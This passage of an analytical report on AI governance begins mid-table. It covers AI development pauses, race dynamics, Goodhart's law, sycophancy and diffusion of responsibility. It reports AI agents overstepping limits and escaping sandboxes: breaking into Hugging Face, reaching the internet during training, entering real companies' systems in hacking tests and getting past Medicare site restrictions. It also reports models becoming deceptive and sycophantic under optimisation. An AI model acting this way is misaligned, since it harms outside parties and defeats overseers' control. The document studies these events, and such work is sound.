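| OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models | An attack by its agents on another company in July | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI: parts of the development and release of Astra, its next flagship model | Test results, announced on 7 August, that could not rule out a critical level of hacking skill | About four weeks |
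| Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Similar but less severe incidents involving its own models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training that gained internet access on 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Tests that found more deception and unauthorised actions | For good, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
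| Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |

In July, during a test of hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

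This pause is a good test of Dafoe's claim that companies in a close race first neglect the precautions that don't help them compete. Customers cannot see how a company monitors its training runs, and the monitoring mainly protects outsiders. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools, which fits the claim. Afterwards it extended the monitoring at considerable cost. This fits the claim only if the attack had made the monitoring valuable to OpenAI itself, which it probably had, since a second break-in would have brought lawsuits and lost customers.

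OpenAI's written rules had a visible effect on Astra. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the level it calls Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and told the White House when tests suggested that the model might have reached that level in hacking. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals in either of its accounts of the delay.

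But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient, so the people who stood to gain from the release also decided when to end the delay. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the rollout began on 3 September and that OpenAI presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. The largest training run had restarted six days earlier.

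Anthropic took similar steps that summer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Safety experts welcomed the two companies' pauses, though some said the companies should do more.

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that weaknesses in software and settings "allowed agents to escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. It also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the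 web's software relies on. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems.

So, contrary to A's argument, a company that paused alone did reduce the danger from its own systems, much as the total risk in the two-firm illustration falls from 10% to 8% if one of two hurrying firms becomes careful. How much OpenAI reduced it is less certain. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not verified the company's fixes. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself judged that it was safe to resume.

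OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence than it seems that companies in the AI race will slow down for safety, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. These are safety failings, but they would also annoy paying customers, who want an agent that reports its work truthfully and leaves other files alone.

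OpenAI did not stop for long either. It planned to keep the underlying model for further training, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up the development of new AI. It is also rated "Critical" for hacking, the level that had delayed the first Astra in August. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters because of these ratings, but still released the model.

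In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast quantity of text. This delay is the best evidence of restraint, because the company acted before anything went wrong. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

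Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, and that Anthropic put off the general release of some advanced models but announced two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Outsiders cannot easily check why a training run starts late. A company might need the extra weeks anyway, for instance because its chips had not arrived, and Anthropic's announcement does not rule that out.

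Three of the six decisions followed incidents, two followed worrying test results, and only one was purely precautionary. Amodei says that a few months often separate the leading American companies, so the delays were not trivial. If the gap is three months, OpenAI's September pause used up about an eighth of it, and Anthropic's delay will use up nearly half. OpenAI paused twice and still launched a model in November that, by InfoCity's account, beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on one test of AI agents, at a twentieth of the cost. A short pause evidently need not put a company out of the race, though no company has yet tried a pause longer than the gap.

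The US government imposed some of the year's other delays. Fortune reported in July that the government had suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies deserve no credit for these delays, but the delays do show that a government can stop a frontier model when it wants to.

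### Did their rivals follow?

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* pointed out that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI announced it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's training was also on hold at the time. About two weeks earlier, Amodei (2026) had urged every frontier company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He wanted AI to advance more slowly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.

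Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did, but left limits on the rate of progress for companies to agree on jointly. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

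OpenAI soon made the same commitment on evaluators. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers the accord a step in the same direction as his own proposal.

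Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

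Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, objects that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as towards safer practices. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the "top" is still not safe enough. He also slightly doubts the recruitment story, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices affected their decision. He welcomes both companies' commitments to the evaluators but reports that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

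This shortfall matters because evaluators who could see a company's training runs could confirm that it had really stopped, as well as spot problems. Without such access, rivals and the public have only the company's word that it has paused. In the Chicago model, a firm's caution slows its rivals only if they believe the caution is real.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability limits and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki did not say where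 the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

Pachocki acknowledges a weakness in using perplexity as a speed limit. Developers train and test their models on different data, so their figures aren't comparable, and OpenAI measured its own on private computer code. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, without any change in its perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of any other developer agreeing to the plan. But OpenAI published its figures first, and Pachocki accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where it stands.

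So far, companies have copied each other's promises to allow inspections much more readily than they have copied each other's pauses, because inspections cost less and do not make a company fall behind its competitors.

### Whose interest does restraint serve?

Sceptics say the companies favour a joint slowdown because it would let the leader keep its lead and save money. *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, a Chinese commentary (苏, 2026), reports that critics suspected OpenAI of proposing common limits to buy itself time. Mills argues that companies must keep outdoing one another to earn back the investment in AI, which Goldman Sachs estimates may exceed $7 trillion over five years.

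It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies call for a slowdown out of self-interest, but that suspicion could apply to any of them. A leader might want a slowdown to stay ahead, and a company that is behind might want one to catch up. If every call for restraint counts as self-serving, no call can be evidence of any other motive. A company's motives are easier to judge from what it gives up while its rivals give up nothing. By that standard, Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence than any essay or proposal, though most of what is known about these sacrifices comes from the companies themselves.

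OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. When it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. In the two-firm illustration, this means politicians and courts had raised L, the amount OpenAI stood to lose. OpenAI may have held back purely out of self-interest, and doing so may still have made people safer.

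Waiting is a real sacrifice for Anthropic because it has enormous bills to pay. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering in history. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that it had raised over $107 billion, including a private sale of shares. WGCU reported that the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. The new shareholders do not have enough votes to make the company hurry. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes and that a separate trust chooses four of the seven directors.

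Anthropic's contracts could put more pressure on it to keep going than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate it would need 13 years of revenue to cover these commitments. It held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which is plenty to survive a delay of six weeks or six months. But it can meet the full commitments only if its revenue keeps growing fast, and for that it will probably need better models. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but it would have to reach that conclusion after committing hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that it can be.

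## What happens when AI is rewarded for what can be measured?

A company that needs fast-growing revenue usually chooses which version of its AI to sell by measuring something, such as how many users come back the next day. This figure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that AI could become so good at pursuing proxies that people gradually lose the ability to influence where their society is going.

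### How measurable goals could take over

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work. But trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano also notes that reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, reported satisfaction is easier to measure than whether people live well, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. In each case, trial and error can improve what is easy to measure but is a poor guide to improving what is hard to measure.

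AI would widen the gap between what institutions measure and what they are meant to achieve, because it can try far more strategies than people can. Institutions already favour measurable goals. A police force can reduce reported burglaries by catching burglars, or by making burglaries so tedious to report that victims give up. A police chief might be ashamed to discourage victims on purpose. But if an AI system tested thousands of small changes to the reporting form and kept those that reduced the number of reports, it could discourage victims without anyone having planned it.

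Christiano expects proxies to diverge from people's real goals in this way across society. In his scenario, companies at first profit by giving customers something of value, but eventually most of the profit will come from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who try to do something useful with their money will end up surrounded by advisers who falsely persuade them that they have succeeded.

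People will notice some of this, and for a while they will fix it by choosing better measures and banning particular abuses. As the systems become more complicated, people will no longer be able to work out fixes by reasoning, so they will have to find them by trial and error too, and judge them by another proxy. A country that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a time. In his 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared the result to being a very rich person who keeps giving instructions, sees nothing happen and cannot find out whom to hold accountable.

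Part II of the essay adds the danger that training could select for AI systems that seek influence. That danger is outside the subject of this report because such systems would come to oppose their overseers.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether Part I is likely enough to worry about. Most people would agree that proxies sometimes mislead. It is harder to know how far a proxy can drift from the real goal, and whether people will fail to correct it.

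### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A chatbot drafts several replies to each question and sends the one that users would rate highest. Of its drafts, 79% are ordinary, and users would rate them 5 out of 10, which is also their real worth. Another 20% are excellent, with a rating and a real worth of 8. The remaining 1% are flattering nonsense that users would rate 9 but is worth only 1.

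| Drafts per question | Average rating | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

With 10 drafts, there is a 90% chance that none is flattering, so the chatbot usually sends an excellent one. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flattering, and the chatbot always sends a flattering draft if there is one. A company that tested the chatbot with 10 drafts would see ratings and real worth rise together, and might conclude that ratings were a safe guide. If it then moved to 100 drafts, ratings would rise again, but users would be worse off than if the chatbot had sent its first draft every time.

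This result depends on the flattering drafts scoring higher than the best honest ones. If users rated flattery at 7 instead of 9, extra drafts would raise the average real worth towards 8. A proxy becomes dangerous when some bad strategy scores better than any good one and the search is strong enough to find it, so not every proxy fails under Goodhart's law.

### Models trained to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second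 form of training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful and did not reward lying as such.

The trained models became modestly more persuasive. The largest improvement was in Qwen's social media posts, which beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

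Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. False claims appeared in 1.7% of Qwen's social media posts before training and in 4.8% afterwards. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the news story reported at least 78. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

The trade-off between winning and honesty is less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different forms of training, and its paired figures for elections come from different models. After training, Qwen misrepresented products in about 15 of 1,024 pitches, up from 9, but its pitches sold hardly any better. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, with false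 claims falling from 7.8% to 5.5%. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased again, but on average false claims in campaign statements did not.

The simulated customers also never received a product. A real customer who finds that the case advertised as silicone is plastic can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that feedback from real users might discourage fabrication.

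In a later experiment, the reward was profit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. If these were $2 and $1, a deal would gain the two agents $1 in total, and a price of $1.50 would split it equally. The researchers rewarded an agent for its share of this gain.

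Training a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain. Training a seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. When another AI model rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, the trained buyers' score fell by 0.35 and the trained sellers' by as much as 0.72. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's maximum, so buyers would have been better off making no deal.

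When one model learned to negotiate by playing both sides, the two agents closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the total gain. This is a small-scale collective action problem, because training each agent to earn more reduced what they earned together. In one example, the trained agents' messages stayed blandly polite, and only their offers became more aggressive. The model that judged honesty could see both agents' price limits, which an outsider reading a real negotiation usually could not.

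Results from other studies are mixed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for how far they moved a listener's beliefs, and two Qwen models made things up more than four times as often after training. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear change in deception after a short run of 50 reinforcement learning steps.

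Agents that lie more do not always win more often. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), some of the better bidding agents lied more when they were explicitly allowed to deceive, but won only 66% of the time, compared with 80% when their instructions did not mention deception. Rewarding agents for winning would therefore favour lies that help them win over lying in general. This is only slightly reassuring, because those lies are probably also harder to catch.

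These experiments are simulations, mostly with small models, but companies tune real products in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that engineers tuned over 15 rounds to be more engaging. Engagement rose strongly over the nine months after launch, and the model broke its instructions 78% less often, so optimising for engagement does not make everything else worse. Neither result shows whether people who spent more time with the chatbot were better off.

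### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

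OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings had probably made the model more sycophantic, and that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

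Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". It had given too much weight to users' approval both in training and in deciding whether to launch.

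Press reports also describe a commercial motive for this, although OpenAI has an interest in presenting it as a technical error. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, ChatGPT's main measure of success had become the share of users who came back each day or week. The version OpenAI chose had won its tests because users returned more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. That count does not establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

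### When do companies fail to correct a bad measure?

OpenAI noticed its mistake within days. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good. This supports the argument that companies will correct a bad proxy once it starts to do harm. Carl Shulman, another researcher, made a broader argument in reply to Christiano, that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse such harms.

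But this fault was easy to catch. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes Altman's admission that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". Annoyed customers complain, and they can leave. Companies have less chance of noticing a harm, and less reason to act on it, when it is slow, falls on people other than their customers, or improves the measured result.

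A test that lasts a few weeks cannot detect harm that takes years to appear. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The imagined email assistant in *TASRA*, which slowly makes a population distrustful, could pass any number of short tests because users like each warning when they read it.

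User ratings also leave out everyone except the user. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother, and it tells her he is entirely to blame. She may give the reply a thumbs-up, but her brother can't rate it. A company that wanted to measure the harm to him would have to look for it, and would gain little commercially by doing so.

A proxy is hardest to correct when the harm itself improves the score. A police force that discourages victims from reporting burglaries receives fewer reports and appears to be succeeding. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the company's leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails could have been mistaken for praise, but according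 to The Decoder the chatbot was validating delusions. They also arrived before the April update, so withdrawing that update cannot have fully solved the problem.

A company's fixes can go wrong for the same reason. Many tests for sycophancy count warmth and validation as warning signs. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) point out that good listeners also show warmth and validation when they disagree with someone. A company that trained its chatbot to pass such a test might make it colder but just as likely to give in on the facts. They also found a simple way to make a model more receptive without making it more deferential, so better measures are possible.

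A better measure also has to keep improving as the search gets stronger. Suppose the company in the earlier example adds a filter that catches 90% of the flattering drafts. If the chatbot then chooses from 1,000 drafts instead of 100, the average real worth of its replies is 3.6, the same as with 100 drafts and no filter. OpenAI did not need a better filter in April 2025, because it could have listened to its own testers, who had sensed that something was wrong. Christiano's argument is about a later time, when the systems are too complicated for any tester to tell when something is wrong.

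## How is responsibility lost when many people each do a small part?

Some of OpenAI's testers said the GPT-4o update felt off, but people in a group often keep such doubts to themselves because they expect somebody else to speak up. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The term is also used when, after harm occurs, so many people have contributed that nobody can say who is to blame, or when the blame falls on whoever happened to be closest to the harm.

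### Leaving it to someone else

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, staged a medical emergency to test whether people are slower to help when they think others could help too. Students at New York University each sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what they thought were other students. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out what anyone else was doing.

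| Other listeners the student believed in | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to help. Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected what they did. If people are this unaware of the effect, a company cannot find out just by asking its staff whether they are leaving problems to one another.

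The victim was almost as likely to get help eventually with five listeners as with one, but the help came more slowly. If five people each have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure, the chance that at least one of them does is 84%, compared with 85% for a single listener. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance.

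The experiment was small, with 52 women in the main comparison, and bystanders often respond better in real emergencies. Darley and Latané began their paper with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 witnesses supposedly watched without calling the police. Later researchers found that the newspaper story behind this claim was badly exaggerated. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

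Unlike people in a street, the students could not see whether anyone else was helping. Employees of a large company are often more like the students. An engineer who notices something odd in a log usually cannot tell whether another team has already reported it.

Waiting for others can also be rational. In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n engineers see the same warning. If anyone investigates, every engineer gains b, but whoever investigates also loses a smaller amount, c. An engineer alone would always investigate, but in a group each would prefer that someone else did.

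Let q be the chance that any one engineer waits. Investigating yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b unless all the others wait too, so it is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. If the engineers all behave alike and none could do better by changing, the two must be equal, which means that qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that nobody investigates is qⁿ, or:

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The results for a cost that is a fifth of the benefit are:

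| Number of engineers | Chance that a given engineer investigates | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

The game has another stable outcome, in which one particular engineer always investigates and the rest always wait. A company can bring this about by assigning the task to one named person. But if the danger is mostly to outsiders, the benefit to the engineer may be too small to justify investigating, and then even an engineer working alone would not investigate.

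Extra reviewers can make things worse for a similar reason. Suppose five people independently check a system and each catches a given fault half the time. All five will miss it only 3% of the time. If each relies on the others and catches it only 10% of the time, all five will miss it 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a single reviewer who checked properly. With these invented numbers, five reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer once each one's chance of catching the fault falls below 13%.

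### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where a policy passes through so many offices that it is hard, even in principle, to say which official is morally responsible for the result. The officials who drafted a policy and the minister who approved it can each say the other was responsible.

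The problem is even harder when no single contribution does noticeable damage. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. The lead in one meal may be too little to notice, but over many meals it can slowly harm people's mental health. If enough people are harmed, the institutions that depend on them suffer too. Each food company could truthfully say that its product made nobody ill. The US government deals with this by testing foods and requiring shops to keep records, so it does not have to trace a particular person's illness to a particular meal.

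The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could understand and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. This differs from the problem of many hands because a responsibility gap could arise even if one person had built and operated the machine alone.

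People usually do find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company that made it.

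The Uber crash of 2018 is partly an example. Uber's engineers had turned off the car's emergency braking, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. In 2020, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been streaming a television programme at the wheel and deserved some of the blame. But it is very hard to keep paying attention in a car that nearly always drives well, and the driver had no say in whether the emergency braking was on.

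Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many popular AI safety methods shift responsibility towards front-line developers and the people who use the product. For example, a hospital might require a nurse to approve every suggestion from an AI system. A nurse who has to approve 200 suggestions in a shift can't be expected to check each one carefully, but will be on record as having approved the one that goes wrong. Kroll and colleagues think that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations work together, so an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified.

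### Where duties fall between the links

A frontier model passes through many organisations. Each can reasonably assume that another has handled a particular duty, so some duties may go undone.

| Organisation or person | What they control | What they may leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The material used for training | Judging whether the trained model is dangerous |
| Developer | Training and safeguards | Checking that an outside test is sealed off |
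| Outside tester | The test environment | Watching what the model does there |
| Cloud host | The computers | Knowing what customers run on them |
| Deployer, which builds a product on the model | The product and who can use it | Making the underlying model safe |
| User | The task | Knowing what the product might do to complete it |
| Regulator | Rules and penalties | Discovering that something has gone wrong |

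The people most likely to suffer may not be in the table. For example, a company whose systems an AI agent enters by mistake has no contract with the developer or the tester. It may not know that either exists, so it cannot complain until somebody tells it what happened. Two sets of events in 2026 illustrate this problem.

### Four rivals and one tester

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of outside companies during tests of the models' hacking skills. In the tests that Anthropic described, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. Irregular, a security firm, ran the test environments for all three developers. ComplexDiscovery reported that Irregular also ran the tests in a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, and attributed Meta's incident to the same problem as Anthropic's.

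The rivals' tests shared a weak point, even though they looked like separate checks on separate models. Irregular designed its tests around an invented company. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular said that, through human error, the company's name overlapped with a real web address. Some of the test environments also had an internet connection left on by mistake.

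Anthropic and Irregular were both at fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which would have been true if the environment had been sealed. Anthropic also set no limits on where the model could search, and says that clear limits would probably have kept it off the internet.

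Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to notice the incidents. Anthropic did not monitor the tests in real time, and admits that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reported that a fourth incident, from January, did not come to light until August.

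Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. At least two companies were involved and there were several opportunities to catch the mistake, but in effect there was only one reviewer, who missed it.

Anthropic told Irregular and began telling the affected organisations on 27 July. It published its account three days later. Irregular told Google about similar incidents at the end of July, so OpenAI's disclosure may have set off a chain of discoveries that ended at Google. If so, that disclosure did more to uncover the problem than months of routine checks.

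Google was slower to tell the public. It informed the US authorities and the three companies whose systems its model had entered, but according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, it disclosed nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. It compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which a company invites security researchers to find and report flaws, but these three companies had given no such invitation.

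The number of incidents is still unclear. The Record reported that Irregular published findings from its own investigation without giving a total, so an outsider cannot check whether every affected company has been contacted.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless post-mortem. In such a post-mortem, investigators ask how a mistake happened, not whose fault it was, so that staff will speak freely. This is sensible inside a company, where fear of punishment could lead staff to hide the next mistake. It is much less useful to the outside companies, which may want to know who will pay for the damage.

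Anthropic's actions support its words to some extent. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and later signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation. It also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though one of its models had carried on after recognising that its target was real. A month later it no longer thought operational problems were the whole explanation. But Anthropic chose these remedies itself, and in its accounts of the incidents it mentions no penalty imposed by anyone outside the company.

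### Eighty-four days to send an email

The Medicare case was simpler, because a single developer ran the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

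Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to trace who knew about this and when. The dates below are Australian.

| Period | Who knew | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI found the incident in a review | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI | 29 days |
| 10 to 19 September | OpenAI and a growing number of officials | 9 days |
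| 19 to 24 September | Senior ministers' offices and the country's AI Safety Institute as well | 5 days |

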